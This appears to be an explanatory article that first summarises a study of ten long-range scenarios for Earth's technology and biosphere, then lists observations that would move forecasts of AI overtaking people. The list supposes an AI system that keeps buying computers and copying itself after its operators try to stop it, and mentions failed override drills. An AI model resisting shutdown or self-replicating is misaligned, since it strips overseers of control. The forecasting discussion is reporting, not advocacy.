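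The researchers listed possible answers to five questions about technology, including how far it overlaps with the biosphere, whether anyone planned it and how autonomous it is. They rejected every combination that contained an implausible pair of answers, which left 11 of the 360. They did the same for economics, politics and society, which reduced 16 combinations to three, and then combined the two sets into ten scenarios for the next thousand years. Anthropic's Claude drafted arguments about which answers were compatible, and the researchers corrected its mistakes and made the final judgements. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

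Four of the 11 technological futures contain fully autonomous technology, meaning machines that deal with one another and with the physical world without human involvement. In two of these, people live alongside the machines, and in the other two the technology leaves Earth. Of the remaining seven, four have technology about as autonomous as today's, including one in which people engineer whole planets. The other three have simpler technology that only helps people deal with the natural world.

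The technosphere and the biosphere don't overlap in any of the four fully autonomous futures, so machines run a separate world instead of managing the living one. This partly reflects the study's method. Its consistency test removed every future in which fully autonomous machines overlapped with the biosphere, although a forest managed entirely by software would be an example of such overlap. The study also excluded futures in which humans die out. It therefore shows that autonomous machines and a living Earth might coexist, but it can't show how likely machines are to take over the biosphere.

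Of the final ten scenarios, four keep growing, three are stable without growth, two have collapsed and then stabilised, and one alternates between growth and collapse. Only one grows fast enough that it might spread to other stars. In three of the ten, technology is widespread, but a distant astronomer could not tell the Earth's atmosphere from the one it had before farming. An expanding technosphere might therefore leave fewer traces in the air than today's does.

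### Observations that would move the dates

Some of the evidence that would make an early overtaking more or less likely could arrive within two years.

- Outside reviews of other AI companies could find the same acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, which would support the earlier dates. If Anthropic's own progress fell back to its pace before October 2025, the later ones would look better. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks it already has.
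- If nobody has an AI that can replace a company's researchers by the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, the forecasts for 2027 will have been wrong. Mowshowitz would find that surprising but not shocking.
- Data centres could pass 950 terawatt-hours well before 2030. That would bring the footprint dates forward, while a fall in investment or a longer chip shortage would push them back.
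- Robots that worked for months without human repairs, or a steep drop in the number of people needed to make chips, would remove some of the leverage people have now.
- An AI system that kept paying for computers and copying itself for months after its operators tried to stop it would be direct evidence for an early overtaking by goals.
- Failed override drills at water, power and conservation agencies would point to an earlier overtaking, and successful ones to a later one.
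- AI companies or governments could agree to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for this, and according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A year-long pause would delay most of the ability milestones. If it held while companies were losing money because of it, it would also be good evidence that people could still change course.
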